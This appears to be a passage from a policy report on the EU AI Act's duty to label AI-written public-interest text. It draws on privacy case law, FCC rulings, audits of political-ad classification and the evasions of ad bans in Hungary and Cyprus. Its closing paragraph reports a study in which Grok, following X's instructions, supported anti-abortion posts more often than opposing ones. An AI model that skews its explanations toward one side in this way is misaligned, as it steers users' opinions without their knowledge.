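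| March 2016 | Florida jury | Awarded damages | No |
| By May 2016 | Florida trial judge | Refused a new trial | Left the jury's answer in place |

In *Bollea v. Gawker Media, LLC et al* (2012), the federal judge treated the Hogan video as a matter of public concern because of Hogan's fame, his family's reality show, his book about an earlier affair, previous reports about the video and his own public remarks. He left the choice of excerpts to Gawker's editors. The Florida appeal court largely agreed in *Gawker Media, LLC v. Bollea* (2014). It accepted that not every part of a celebrity's private life is a matter of public concern, but thought the public controversy over the affair and the tape clearly made this video one.

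The decisions differed partly because the first three rulings were about whether to stop publication, which American courts almost never do, while the jury was deciding whether Hogan should be paid for the harm. The federal judge expressly left room for a later damages claim. But besides ruling that Hogan had not met the high standard for an injunction, the appeal court found that the video addressed matters of public concern, and the jury could award damages only if it found the opposite.

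The conflict also reflects the old choice between judging the whole article and judging only the private fact. The appeal court linked the excerpts to the report on the affair. According to *Wrestling with Hulk Hogan's Litigation Legacy for Online Journalism* (Calvert, 2025), the verdict meant that the affair may have been newsworthy but watching the tape was not.

Gawker's lawyer could have found support for both views in earlier cases. In California, a court had held that a television report could show brief excerpts from another celebrity sex tape. But in *Toffoloni* (2009), the federal appeals court that covers Florida had refused to protect a magazine that printed old nude photographs of a murdered woman, because they had nothing to do with her murder. Gawker's excerpts were related to its story, so the lawyer might reasonably have thought the California case was closer. The Florida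 judges also cited Hogan's remarks on a radio show, which a celebrity news site reported five days after Gawker's post. It was fair to consider those remarks when deciding whether the video could stay online, but the lawyer could not have taken them into account before Gawker posted it.

The two sides even disagreed about who should decide. Gawker argued in its briefs, which Litigation & Trial (2016) quotes at length, that public concern was a legal question for the judge. Hogan's lawyers replied that a jury should decide first and that judges should then review its answer independently, as they had in *Snyder*. If judges send a case to a jury whenever reasonable people could disagree, as the Ninth Circuit proposed in *Virgil*, juries will decide the hardest cases, and because juries don't give reasons, later publishers will get very little guidance from their verdicts.

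The jury in Hogan's suit against Gawker took six hours to award him $115 million, according to Reuters' *Hulk Hogan Wins Millions in Sex Tape Suit Against Gawker* (2016), and then added $25 million in punitive damages. The amount was as hard to predict as whether the tape would count as public interest speech. Gawker complained that the $60 million for emotional distress was 24 times what a Florida court had awarded parents who watched their baby die during delivery.

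After the verdict, legal experts thought Gawker could still win on appeal, as Ax (2016) reported in *Gawker could still win Hulk Hogan case despite $115 million verdict*. No higher court decided whether the jury was right, because Gawker went bankrupt and gave up its appeal in a settlement that paid Hogan $31 million and a share of the proceeds from the company's sale (GBH, 2016).

### Footballers and two English judges

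English judges have repeatedly had to decide whether a footballer's affair is a matter of public interest. In *A v B plc* (2002), the Court of Appeal refused to stop a newspaper from reporting a Premier League player's affairs with two women. Lord Woolf reasoned that footballers are role models for young people, whether or not they want to be, and that their bad behaviour could set an unfortunate example. He also thought courts should consider whether newspapers could survive commercially without such stories.

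The argument later lost support among judges. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), different judges in the same court doubted that anyone could become a role model involuntarily. Baroness Hale said in *Jameel* that "vapid tittle-tattle" about footballers' wives and girlfriends interested many people but had no real public interest. A newspaper's lawyer might reasonably have concluded that the law had turned against such stories.

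In *Terry v Persons Unknown* (2010), Mr Justice Tugendhat refused to stop newspapers from reporting an affair of the England footballer John Terry. He suggested that people in a plural society must be free to criticise others' conduct as harmful or wrong, because public opinion develops through such discussion. On this view, a story about a footballer's infidelity can contribute to a debate about morality even if he holds no public office. Tugendhat also refused because he thought Terry was mainly worried about his commercial reputation, which privacy law does not exist to protect.

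Wragg's 2011 article *Fickle Justice* contrasted Tugendhat with Mr Justice Eady, then the two most senior and experienced judges hearing these claims. Eady was sceptical of stories about private lives, and in Wragg's reading counted speech as a contribution to democracy only if it concerned the use or abuse of public resources. Eady wrote outside court that a "kiss and tell" story would rarely involve a genuine public interest. In *CDE v MGN*, he stopped a newspaper from publishing a woman's account of intimate messages from a married man who often appeared on television. He added that defendants could not win merely by thinking up a public interest argument in hindsight.

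Wragg complained that Eady and Tugendhat started from different ideas of what public interest means, so a claimant's chances depended too much on which of them heard the case. He accepted that judges may reach different results when their cases have different facts. Appeals did little to correct the inconsistency between the two judges, because the Court of Appeal had said it would be slow to interfere with the first judge's balancing.

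Eady defended the method, writing that circumstances vary almost infinitely and that people who follow privacy cases should not be too quick to see inconsistency or changes in the law. He also said the questions a judge must ask are so straightforward that it would be hard to get them wrong. That may be true, but two judges can ask the right question and disagree about what would count as an answer. Eady himself acknowledged that responsibility for the decision tends to rest with the individual judge.

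The contrast between the two judges is only suggestive, because they decided different cases, and a footballer's affair differs from private messages sent by a television personality. The Court of Appeal had also begun to favour Eady. It upheld his reasoning about a pop singer's former relationship in *Ntuli v Donald* and overruled Tugendhat on a claimant's anonymity in *JIH*. Wragg hoped that the European Court of Human Rights would settle the matter by endorsing the sceptical approach in Princess Caroline's next case. The court's 2012 judgment did not endorse that approach and left most of the balancing to national judges.

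### How a regulator reads "news"

A regulator might draw the line more predictably than the courts, since a single agency applies the same words to every broadcaster and can publish guidance in advance. Under the American equal-time rule, a station that gives airtime to a candidate for public office must offer equal opportunities to the candidate's rivals, and the FCC decides which appearances are exempt as news.

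In 1959 the FCC ruled that Chicago stations that had shown the mayor in news reports owed airtime to Lar Daly, a fringe candidate. Within months, Congress exempted newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries in which the candidate's appearance is incidental, and live coverage of news events from this requirement. Each must be "bona fide", a term the law does not define. The exemptions remain in place, but the FCC has changed its interpretation of them several times.

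The FCC has changed its position on whether candidates' debates are exempt as news events. In 1962 it decided that they were not. In 1975 it decided that they were exempt if someone other than the broadcaster organised them, and in 1983 it extended the exemption to debates organised by broadcasters themselves. A station that staged the same debate in each of those years would have owed airtime to the excluded candidates in 1962 and 1975, but not in 1983.

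The FCC also gradually extended the interview exemption beyond traditional news programmes. It asks whether a programme is regularly scheduled, whether the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it, and whether they choose guests for their newsworthiness rather than to help a candidate. It exempted the daytime talk show *Donahue* in 1984. In 2006 its staff exempted Jay Leno's interview on *The Tonight Show* with Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was running for re-election as governor of California.

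For nearly 20 years, broadcasters' lawyers could reasonably treat talk show interviews with candidates as exempt from the equal-time rule. In January 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau told stations not to assume that the Leno decision covered other programmes, and said it had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify for the exemption. The following month, after CBS's lawyers raised the rule, Stephen Colbert's late-night show released an interview with James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, on YouTube instead of broadcasting it.

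The Bureau could say it was only reading the Leno decision narrowly, since staff had decided that case on its own facts. Stations can also ask the FCC for a ruling in advance, which no newspaper can get from a libel court. But the episode shows that guidance makes a standard predictable only as long as the regulator keeps to it. The European Commission's list of public interest topics has a similar weakness, because the Commission can revise it.

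### Why reported cases exaggerate the disagreement

The disputes in this section are not a fair sample, so they can't show how often the line is predictable. Lawsuits are expensive, so people tend to settle or drop a dispute when both sides expect the same result. The cases that go on to trial and appeal are more likely to be ones that could go either way, as the American scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984. Supreme courts then choose the most difficult of these.

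Under Priest and Klein's model, claimants win about half the cases that reach a verdict when both sides have equal stakes. In Skinner-Thompson's count, far fewer claims, 18%, survived. The comparison is rough because he didn't count verdicts, but it suggests that many people bring weak privacy claims and that judges reject them without much difficulty. The selection of cases probably makes the law look less predictable than it is, and more so in supreme courts than in ordinary rulings.

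Money also affects which disputes go to trial. The billionaire Peter Thiel, whom a Gawker publication had outed as gay, secretly paid for Hogan's case. Thiel told The New York Times that his legal team had looked for claimants who would otherwise have accepted "a pittance for a settlement", according to Litigation & Trial. Without his money, Hogan might have settled early, leaving no verdict to cite as evidence.

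The selection of disputes that reach court can also hide uncertainty, because no one sues over a doubtful story that an editor drops. For example, there was no ruling on whether the Talarico interview was news.

### What a flexible standard offers in return

Defenders of flexible standards can fairly reply that a more predictable test might give worse results. California could have made *Geiser* easy by protecting only speech that mentions a pending law or official decision, but then people chanting on a pavement about evictions would have had no protection. English courts could have ruled that affairs are always private, but that rule would also have protected a minister who gave a lover a government job.

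Standards can also become clearer as judges decide more cases. After *Geiser*, California lawyers know that a personal grievance doesn't stop a protest from raising a public issue. But that clarity took more than six years of litigation and depended on a higher court willing to replace the lower courts' reasoning. English appeal judges were more reluctant to do so in privacy cases, and Gawker's case settled before a higher court could.

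*Geiser* also made the line more predictable by widening the category of public interest speech. If a labelling law used the same test, lawyers would nearly always advise adding the label, which would make their advice simple.

Unpredictability does less harm under Article 50(4) than it did to Gawker. A deployer who can't tell whether a text concerns a matter of public interest can label it anyway or ask an editor to review it, and neither choice stops publication. An editor who was unsure about the Hogan video could avoid the risk only by leaving out the excerpts.

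## Whether the line can be applied to millions of items

California's courts spent years deciding whether one picket raised a public issue, but a website that publishes a thousand unreviewed AI-written items a day has to decide daily which of them need a label. It could label everything, but to label only what the law requires, it will need software to do most of the sorting.

Deployers have had to sort texts this way only since August 2026. Social networks have sorted political advertisements for much longer, and researchers have measured how often the networks got it wrong.

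### Facebook's political advertisements

After Russian operatives used Facebook ads to influence American voters in 2016, Facebook and Google began checking the identity of people who bought election ads in the United States. Facebook also checked buyers of ads about "issues of national importance". American election regulators had not restricted issue ads because the category was too hard to define, as Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) recount in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*. Advertisers had to declare ads that fell under Facebook's policy, and Facebook used software and some human reviewers to look for undeclared ads.

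Matias and colleagues tested Google and Facebook during the 2018 congressional elections. Their volunteers posted 477 software-generated ads, including ads for government websites and for civic events unrelated to the election. Google made no mistakes. Facebook wrongly blocked 4.2% of the ads it received, including 17.5% of those for government websites. Google's policy covered a narrower category, which probably helped it avoid such errors.

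That test could not show how many political ads the companies missed. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) measured both kinds of error on a much larger scale. It covered 33.8 million ads that ran between July 2020 and February 2021 on 215,030 Facebook pages, each of which had run at least one political ad. Advertisers had declared about 4.1 million of them as political, so the harder decisions concerned the rest.

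To estimate how often Facebook wrongly treated an ad as political, three of the researchers examined 300 American ads that Facebook had removed for lacking a declaration. Using Facebook's definition, they judged 55% of the ads to be non-political. To count the political ads that Facebook missed, the team looked at candidates, parties and other plainly political advertisers, who had to declare every ad, whatever its subject.

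| Undeclared ads | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Facebook detected them, and they were political or the researchers could not agree | 32,487 |
| Facebook detected them, but they were not political | 40,191 |
| Facebook missed them, although a plainly political advertiser had placed them | 116,963 |

Facebook therefore misjudged 83% of these ads, the figure given in Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*. The percentage leaves out millions of ordinary ads that Facebook rightly ignored and any it stopped before they ran. It also leaves out undeclared social-issue ads that charities and companies ran and Facebook missed, because the researchers did not try to count those.

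Most of the misses came from poor enforcement and had little to do with a vague definition. Many advertisers had described their pages as belonging to a politician or political organisation, so Facebook could have applied a bright-line rule based on who was advertising, without judging any topic. Yet it caught only 6,010 of the 122,973 ads that plainly political advertisers failed to declare. It missed less than 1% of such advertisers' political ads in the United States, compared with up to 45% in Malaysia.

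Of the 166 ads in the sample that Facebook wrongly detected as political, 73 were for commercial products or services, and the researchers often could not tell why Facebook had flagged them. Another 42 concerned COVID-19 or other health matters. The software probably flagged a few ads because of a single word, as with a shop called Mayors.

Facebook's owner, Meta, did no better in Europe a few years later. *Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024) estimated that Meta moderated only 7.7% of undeclared political ads in 16 EU countries. More than 60% of the ads it did moderate as political fell outside its own guidelines.

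For *No Embargo in Sight*, an earlier report on Meta's EU ads, Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin trained a language model on more than 3,000 hand-labelled ads and ran it on 30 million ads from January and February 2024. They estimated that Meta caught 22.8% of undeclared political ads in Ireland but only 3.9% in Hungary.

These percentages depend on the researchers' own classifier. Bouchaud told CNRS News that only about 2% of the 30 million ads were political. If the classifier had wrongly flagged 2% of the commercial ads as political, there would have been almost as many false positives as real political ads, and Meta would have seemed to miss far more than it did. Better evidence comes from 293 undeclared political ads in France that named President Macron, since anyone can check for a name. Meta moderated 16.3% of them.

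Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU when new rules on political advertising took effect in October 2025, but to enforce a ban they still have to decide which ads are political. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reports that Meta's ban prevents fact-checkers and civil society groups from promoting material on public policy.

### Disagreement among people

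Audits like these need a correct answer to compare with the platform's decision, and people often disagree about the correct answer. Sosnovik and Goga (2021), in *Understanding the Complexity of Detecting Political Ads*, studied 54,600 Facebook ads that American volunteers had seen between 2018 and 2020. At least three volunteers had voted on whether each ad was political, and they disagreed about more than half of the ads. Advertisers had declared most of the ads political, but for 17% of those, most volunteers thought the ad was not political.

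The disagreement was mainly about social issues. Volunteers often did not see charities' ads as political, even when the charity had declared them political. Advertisers often failed to declare ads about the economy or civil rights that volunteers considered political. Some of the ads asked for donations to end world hunger. Hunger is a matter of concern to society, but an appeal for money may have no connection with any election or law.

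The study overstates how often people would disagree about ads in general. ProPublica, the news organisation that collected the ads, could share only those that the advertiser had declared political or that at least one volunteer had called political, so ads that everyone would have agreed were not political, such as ordinary ads for shoes, were mostly missing. The volunteers also had no definition of "political" to follow.

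People using the same definition can still disagree about which ads are political. Le Pochat and colleagues used Facebook's definition and discussed the ads on which they differed, but could not agree about 23% of the ads that Facebook had detected as political. In some of these ads the political element was incidental, such as a candidate's sign in the garden of a house for sale. The researchers disagreed about only 5% of the ads that advertisers had declared as political.

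People agree more easily about who is speaking than about whether the speech is political. Two political scientists matched Australian advertisers to parties for Civelli and colleagues, and their agreement scored 0.906 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, two people judging whether posts were political scored 0.74. The studies used different material, so the comparison is rough, but it supports Le Pochat and colleagues' recommendation that Facebook add simple rules based on who the advertiser is.

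### What language models can do

Language models have made it much easier to classify millions of texts. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to sort about 187 million posts, and the model classified 62 million as political. In an earlier test on 500 posts hand-picked by the researchers, half of them political, it classified about 97% correctly. Hand-picked posts are probably easier to classify than average. Even at 97% accuracy, the model would have misclassified about 5.6 million of the 187 million posts.

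*Beyond the Link* (Martinez-Serra, De La Fuente and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on news from France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of the models agreed closely with human coders, although some caught nearly all the political articles but also wrongly flagged many others. The coders disagreed with each other most often about articles on the economy, health and education.

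These researchers were looking for political content, a narrower category than matters of public interest. The European Commission's list of such matters includes public health and economic developments, so many of the articles the coders disagreed on would clearly qualify under Article 50(4). But the wider category has its own borderline cases, such as a food supplement company's claim that a pill "supports healthy joints".

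### Why a better classifier won't settle it

Suppose ten careful people read an AI-written report on a small company's quarterly sales, and five of them think it concerns the public. A classifier has to label the report one way or the other, and half of the readers will disagree with either label. Training it on more examples doesn't help, because whoever labels the examples must first decide which five readers are right.

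Sosnovik and Goga trained four classifiers, using ads that different groups of advertisers and volunteers had labelled political. All four were good at finding ads that everyone considered political, but worse at finding ads that only a few people considered political. The sets of ads they picked out overlapped by between 82% and 97%. Each classifier had partly learned the opinions of the people who labelled its examples.

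More capable models still have this problem. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated sorting tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models all followed the same instructions. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also tended to disagree about the same texts as the researchers did.

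This makes it hard to treat every disagreement with a person as the model's mistake. It also suggests that replacing the model with a human reader would not settle the hardest cases. But the researchers were not experts in all 14 subjects, and specialists might have agreed more often.

Agreement rose when Nakamura and colleagues clarified vague instructions. The Commission could similarly specify whether a small company's quarterly report needs a label. But it would then be choosing where to draw the line, and no measurement of accuracy could show that it had chosen correctly. Very precise instructions would also produce odd results, as bright-line rules do.

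Researchers can sometimes avoid settling on one answer when people disagree about a post. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) uses TikTok posts related to a German state election and records each person's answers to questions such as whether a post is political. A researcher can report that two out of three people said yes, but a website has to either label the post as political or leave the label off.

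### Labels on social networks in 2026

The EU's duty to label deepfakes applies whatever their subject, so it can help show whether sorting is easier when topic doesn't matter. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) examined how Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled AI content in August and September 2026. They collected 10,722 posts by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and a few terms related to AI. Three of the researchers then assessed a sample of 500 against criteria based on the Commission's guidelines.

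Of the 400 sampled posts from searches on public affairs, 43 were identified as deepfakes, and only 14 of those (33%) carried a platform's AI label. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

The researchers also made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to several platforms. Fifteen of the files contained machine-readable signals that they were AI-generated, but the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads. X labelled 7 of 17, and Instagram 14 of 17. Platforms could fix many of these failures by checking for standard signals more consistently, without judging what a post means. They would have much less evidence to check in plain text, which can't carry metadata.

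Deciding which posts were deepfakes required judgement. The researchers' agreement on the main questions, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.59 to 0.69 before they discussed their differences. They called the boundary "highly subjective", especially for videos that mixed real and AI-generated segments. So a rule that ignores topic can still be hard to apply consistently if it depends on how content appears to an audience.

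The numbers are small, and Rijsbosch and colleagues did not assess whether the platforms had broken the law. The Digital Services Act makes labels optional for platforms, and many of the people who posted the videos may have been acting privately, which would put them outside the AI Act's duty.

### A worked example

Classification errors add up in a large collection of texts. Suppose a company publishes 100,000 unreviewed AI-written texts, of which 20% concern matters of public interest. Its classifier is right about 90% of the texts in each group. It labels 18,000 of the 20,000 public interest texts and misses 2,000. It also labels 8,000 of the 80,000 other texts, so 31% of its 26,000 labels are unnecessary.

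The result changes a great deal if public interest texts are more or less common, even when the classifier stays the same.

| Share of texts on public interest topics | Labels applied | Unnecessary labels | Unnecessary share of labels | Texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58,000 | 4,000 | 7% | 6,000 |
| 20% | 26,000 | 8,000 | 31% | 2,000 |
| 2% | 11,600 | 9,800 | 84% | 200 |

The last row uses the share of political ads that Bouchaud found in Europe. When nearly all texts fall outside the category, even a small error rate among them produces more unnecessary labels than correct ones. Facebook blocked only 4.2% of the harmless test ads in 2018, yet more than half of the ads it detected in 2020 and 2021 were not political. The same effect helps explain this difference, because the first figure is a share of harmless ads and the second is a share of the ads that Facebook acted on.

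The 8,000 unnecessary labels do little harm to the company in the example, and they are true, because AI did write the texts. Facebook's false positives were more serious because it took the ads down. But if labels become too common, readers may stop noticing them, as the EBU warned, and the company may lose some readers who avoid AI-written text.

A label could do more harm if a platform also uses it to decide what to show people. In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, Sekwenz (2026) warns that false labels may lead platforms to demote or remove content, and argues that people need an explanation and a way to appeal. Platforms had reported about 153 million moderation decisions on synthetic media to an EU database by April 2026. About 130 million of these were removals, and only 1.4 million were labels. The figures don't show that platforms removed the content because AI had made it.

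The 2,000 missed texts mainly affect readers, who might read an AI-written report on lead in their drinking water without knowing that nobody had checked it. The company also risks a fine, and competitors that label their texts properly may be at a disadvantage. Readers of smaller languages could be worse off, because a classifier that is right 90% of the time overall may do much better in English than in Hungarian, as Meta's moderation did.

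A company that fears fines more than unnecessary labels can set its classifier to label more texts. Suppose it then catches 98% of the public interest texts but is right about only 70% of the others. It would miss 400 texts instead of 2,000, but it would apply 43,600 labels, 55% of them unnecessary. It could not make the same choice for texts on which people disagree, because it could not know which of its answers a regulator would count as errors.

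Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models and sending the texts they disagree on to a person. If the models disagreed on 5% of the texts in the example, someone would have to read 5,000 texts. It might be better for that person to check a text's facts than to decide which category its topic belongs in, because the editorial exception could then remove the need for a label, whatever the subject. But checking facts takes longer than choosing a category, so a company that publishes unreviewed text to save money would probably label the disputed texts instead.

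## How duties are avoided and what drafting prevents it

A website that publishes unreviewed AI-written news can easily comply with Article 50(4) by labelling it. The site gains from hiding its use of AI only if the label would hurt it, for example by reducing readers' trust or subscriptions. Experiments on whether labels have such effects have had mixed results.

### What a label costs a publisher

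Readers say they want to know when journalists use AI, but many trust a story less once they are told. In a 2024 survey by Trusting News, which researches how newsrooms can earn trust, 94% of people wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI, according to WYSO's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026). In follow-up research, 42% said they were less likely to trust a story after seeing a disclosure. Ten newsrooms that already used AI took part, according to Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*.

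Publishers may lose readers' trust by disclosing AI use even when the law requires the notice. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The damage may not spread far, though. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a survey of a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. An AI label made a news article about a proposed policy seem less accurate, but its broader effects were limited.

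Publishers care more about subscriptions than about trust ratings. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, asked people to read short news articles that ChatGPT had lightly edited or largely written, and say whether they would subscribe to the outlet. Half said yes when the articles had no notice, 44% with a one-line notice and 28% with a detailed notice explaining what the AI had done. Average trust in the outlet stayed around 10 out of 15.

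The researchers analysed data from only 34 people, and everyone read the articles without notices first, so tiredness or boredom may explain some of the fall. They also excluded six people who had overlooked a notice in at least one session. Ordinary readers overlook notices too, so a label would cause a smaller fall in practice than in the experiment.

The AI Act requires something close to the one-line notice. The detailed notices put off the most subscribers, but they said that a human had reviewed the article, and an article that has had genuine human review usually needs no label under the Act.

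A larger experiment, which tested pictures rather than text, found no average effect. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a real photograph or a nearly identical AI image, with or without a credit or label. In each group, between 36.5% and 39.3% asked for the outlet's newsletter. People who believed the picture was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was real. The researchers could randomly assign labels but not beliefs, so people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its picture.

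A short label therefore probably does an established newspaper little harm. A website that would have to admit that software wrote nearly everything has more to fear, and it may decide not to disclose this even without firm evidence that disclosure would hurt it.

### When platforms stopped selling political ads

The EU has already tested what happens when a duty depends on whether a message is political. Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which has applied since 10 October 2025, covers messages that people normally pay to spread, or that a campaign or an organisation's own staff produce. Such a message counts as political advertising on either of two grounds:

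- **Sponsor:** it is by, for or on behalf of a political actor, such as a candidate, unless it is purely private or purely commercial.
- **Likely influence:** it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of laws and regulations.

The sponsor ground is close to a bright-line rule, because anyone can look up whether an advertiser is a candidate. The influence ground is a standard, needed to cover advertisers that are not themselves political actors, such as a charity that buys ads supporting a bill on river pollution.

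The regulation requires platforms to label political ads, archive them and publish details of spending and targeting. It also restricts the use of sensitive personal data and bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote, as Politis' *Meta to Halt Paid Political Advertising Across the EU Starting October 6* explains. The regulation does not cover unpaid posts.

Google and Meta avoided these duties by leaving the EU market for political ads. Google stopped selling them on 22 September 2025, and Meta stopped selling political, electoral and social issue ads there on 6 October. *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics* (Sours, 2025), written for Meta, blamed "an untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty". *Political Advertising After the TTPA* (Sifaoui, 2025) argued that the companies had built their systems to predict who would respond to an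 ad, not to keep records that a regulator could check. Once the law required them to classify ads, they could also be penalised for mistakes.

Meta and Google's bans on political ads were lawful, but they removed much of the transparency the regulation was meant to create. Google also deleted seven years of European political ad history, according to *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025), an analysis by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc. The bans also depended on identifying political ads, which earlier audits had found Meta did badly.

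### Hungary: a cartoon fox and a new local news page

*The Houdini Ads*, a study by the think tank Political Capital (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025), reports that government-affiliated advertisers in Hungary paid for 87% of the roughly €10.6 million spent on political ads on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025. After the bans, most large political advertisers disappeared, and those that stayed changed their ads.

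The Hungarian government put up billboards showing Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, but left her face out of a nearly identical Meta ad. Meta's system let through a cartoon promoted by the National Resistance Movement, which the researchers describe as a government proxy. In the cartoon, a fox warns animals beside the river Tisza about a property tax. Tisza is also the name of the main opposition party, so Hungarian viewers would have understood the message at once.

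Meta eventually recognised most of the movement's ads as political. In an update, *The Houdini Ads* (Krekó and Molnár) counted 94 ads for nine AI-generated videos by mid-February 2026. Meta had labelled 89 of them as political, but only after the movement had spent at least €148,000. The most popular video had 28 million views in a country of fewer than ten million people, while similar videos without paid promotion had between 14,000 and 57,000. Researchers can learn who paid from a correct label applied after the campaign has ended, but by then voters have already seen the ad.

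The campaign group Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) followed the case until the day before the April election. By late March the movement had launched 183 ads, including slightly altered copies of ads that Meta had removed, according to Liberties' *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026). Meta dealt with each ad separately and did not effectively stop the movement from buying more. A profile created on 30 March with a Russian businessman's picture reached at least 6.8 million users within days.

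Other advertisers disguised the page instead of the ad. In an earlier brief with the same title, Liberties described three new Facebook pages that looked like lifestyle, entertainment or regional news outlets. The pages ran 1,257 ads for videos featuring the justice minister, who was standing for parliament. Meta classified 45 of the ads, or 4%, as political.

The Hungarian translation of Meta's policy may have been part of the problem. The English version bans any ad by, on behalf of or about a candidate, but Liberties points out that the Hungarian version can be read as banning a candidate's ad only if it tries to influence the election. Meta could have enforced the English wording by blocking known candidates' accounts, whereas the Hungarian wording required someone to judge every ad and let candidates present theirs as local information.

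Hunyadi and colleagues found political ads on Google in Hungary under headings such as "Autos and Vehicles" and "Beauty and Personal Care", with near-identical ads under different headings. They suggest that Google may have deliberately narrowed its political category or that its software may be inaccurate, so a wrong heading isn't proof that the advertiser chose it. The monitors were also looking for violations, mostly by one side, so their counts can't be used to estimate the share of attempted political ads that got through.

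### Cyprus: checking the ad or the advertiser

Researchers in Cyprus had a better starting point, an official list of all 753 candidates in the May 2026 parliamentary election. The Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory (MedDMO) searched the platforms' ad libraries for the names of candidates and parties. Carolan (2026) reports the results in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*.

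| Platform | Political ads found despite the ban | What enforcement looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least 2,457 | Asked buyers whether an ad was political but did not check whether they were candidates |
| TikTok | 887, from 67 advertisers | Removed one ad in the first 220 days |
| Google | 15, from one advertiser | Verified the identity of the account holder |

Many of the Meta ads came from candidates' official accounts, and one candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. Meta could have caught these ads with the list the researchers used, but it removed less than 1% of the election ads while they were running. After the researchers met the company, 687 takedown notices appeared within 30 hours. The project took two people about a month each, so a lack of resources is a poor excuse for a company of Meta's size.

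Google's low number suggests that checking the advertiser works better than checking the ad. But some of the difference may not be real, because Google removes banned ads from its public library while Meta leaves them visible. Identity checks also work less well against people who hide their identity. MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* describes five anonymous operations that together ran more than 450 ads. Some of these operations replaced their accounts after a platform acted against them.

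### Who lost when the ads went

The bans hurt advertisers who obeyed them. In the six weeks to 11 February, pages affiliated with Fidesz, Hungary's governing party at the time, ran 456 ads, while Tisza ran none. AlgoSoc adds that small parties for pensioners or animal rights, and little-known local candidates, had used targeted ads to reach their voters.

However, a ban on political ads could have reduced the advantage of large, rich parties, since centre-left and centre-right parties accounted for at least half of political spending on Meta in eight of the ten EU countries AlgoSoc compared. AlgoSoc responds that attention then depends more on algorithms that reward provocation. Until journalists exposed them, two far-right Dutch members of parliament secretly ran a Facebook page of AI-generated memes that drew more engagement than any other political page in the country.

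Article 50(4) is less likely to drive publishers out of the market, because adding a label is far easier than building an archive of spending and targeting data. Its weak points are more like those Hungarian advertisers exploited. A text can look like something the rule doesn't cover, and the person responsible can use someone else to conceal their role.

### Routes around the text label

The text duty has applied for only four months, so most of the evidence comes from political advertising. The legal positions in this table follow the European Commission's guidelines (2026), which a court could reject.

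| Route | Does it avoid the label? | Evidence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the text advertising | Yes, unless it makes claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability | Only possible; political ads have run under commercial headings | Label by default |
| Call it opinion | No, because communicating opinions counts as informing | Only possible | Label by default; advance rulings |
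| Approve it without reading it | No, but outsiders can't easily tell | Only possible | Named editor, review records, sampling audits |
| Claim personal use | Yes, if the person earns no regular income from it and isn't acting for an organisation | Only possible; politicians have hidden behind anonymous pages | Trigger by actor or reach |
| Publish from abroad | No, if the publisher foresees readers in the EU | Only possible; foreign disinformation is documented | Provider marking |
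| Answer users privately | Yes, because the text is not published | Documented as a practice, not as deliberate avoidance | Notice that the user is dealing with AI |

The exemption for personal use covers more than its name suggests. The Commission's examples of exempt activity include a private individual who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. An unpaid activist with 300,000 followers could therefore post AI-written reports on the playing field sale without a label, while a local newspaper with 5,000 readers would need one. If the buyer of the field asked the activist to post the reports, the exemption would probably not apply, but someone would have to discover the request before the labelling duty could be enforced.

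A company may also avoid the labelling duty by hiring an agency. The Commission says a company is not a deployer if it merely commissions an advertisement and does not decide whether or how the agency uses AI. The same reasoning could apply to articles. The agency would then have to label any text it published that fell under the duty, but a small independent agency faces a much lower maximum fine than a large client. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* advises companies to write contracts with agencies and journalists that assign the labelling duty to whoever makes the decisions. These contracts help honest clients, but a client that wants to avoid the duty can deliberately leave the decisions to the agency.

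Private answers are the clearest case of text that reaches many people without counting as published. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied a feature on X that uses the Grok model to explain other people's posts. Using a copy of X's public instructions, they asked Grok to explain 78 posts about abortion, half on each side. Grok supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights, mainly because of one instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives".

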